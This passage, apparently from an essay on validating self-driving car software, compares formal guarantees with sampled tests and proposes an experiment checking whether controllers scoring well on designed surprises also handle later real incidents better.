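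A formal guarantee covers every event that satisfies its assumptions, including events nobody imagined, so it doesn't require a sample of unforeseen failures. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between proofs, which may rest on a wrong model, and sampled tests, which may miss rare events. A guarantee also lets engineers test its assumptions rather than count crashes. Every hard stop, for example, tests the assumption about braking, so engineers can check it much faster than they can test for crashes. Assumptions about perception are harder to check, because the car usually has no independent record of what it failed to detect.

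Driving on real roads is the only source of unforeseen events that does not depend on a designer's imagination. However, these events accumulate slowly, and sometimes people are injured. Once engineers have corrected the fault behind an event, that event no longer counts as unforeseen for the new software.

### Checking the tests against later events

Experiments could address part of the dispute about designed tests. Researchers could keep frozen copies of several controllers, some with a fallback and some without, and score them on surprises devised by an independent team. They would then wait for real incidents that nobody on either team had listed, recreate them in simulation and run the frozen copies on them.

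If the designed surprises are informative, the controllers that handled them better should also handle later incidents better. Suppose two controllers perform differently in 30 later incidents, and the one with the better test score does better in 22. If test scores had no predictive value and the incidents were independent, a result at least this good would occur less than 1% of the time. That would be evidence that a designed test can reveal protection against events its designer did not foresee. If the test scores predicted no better than a coin toss, developers would have little reason to choose a fallback by its score. They would do better to rely on guarantees whose assumptions they can monitor and on detailed records of every takeover.
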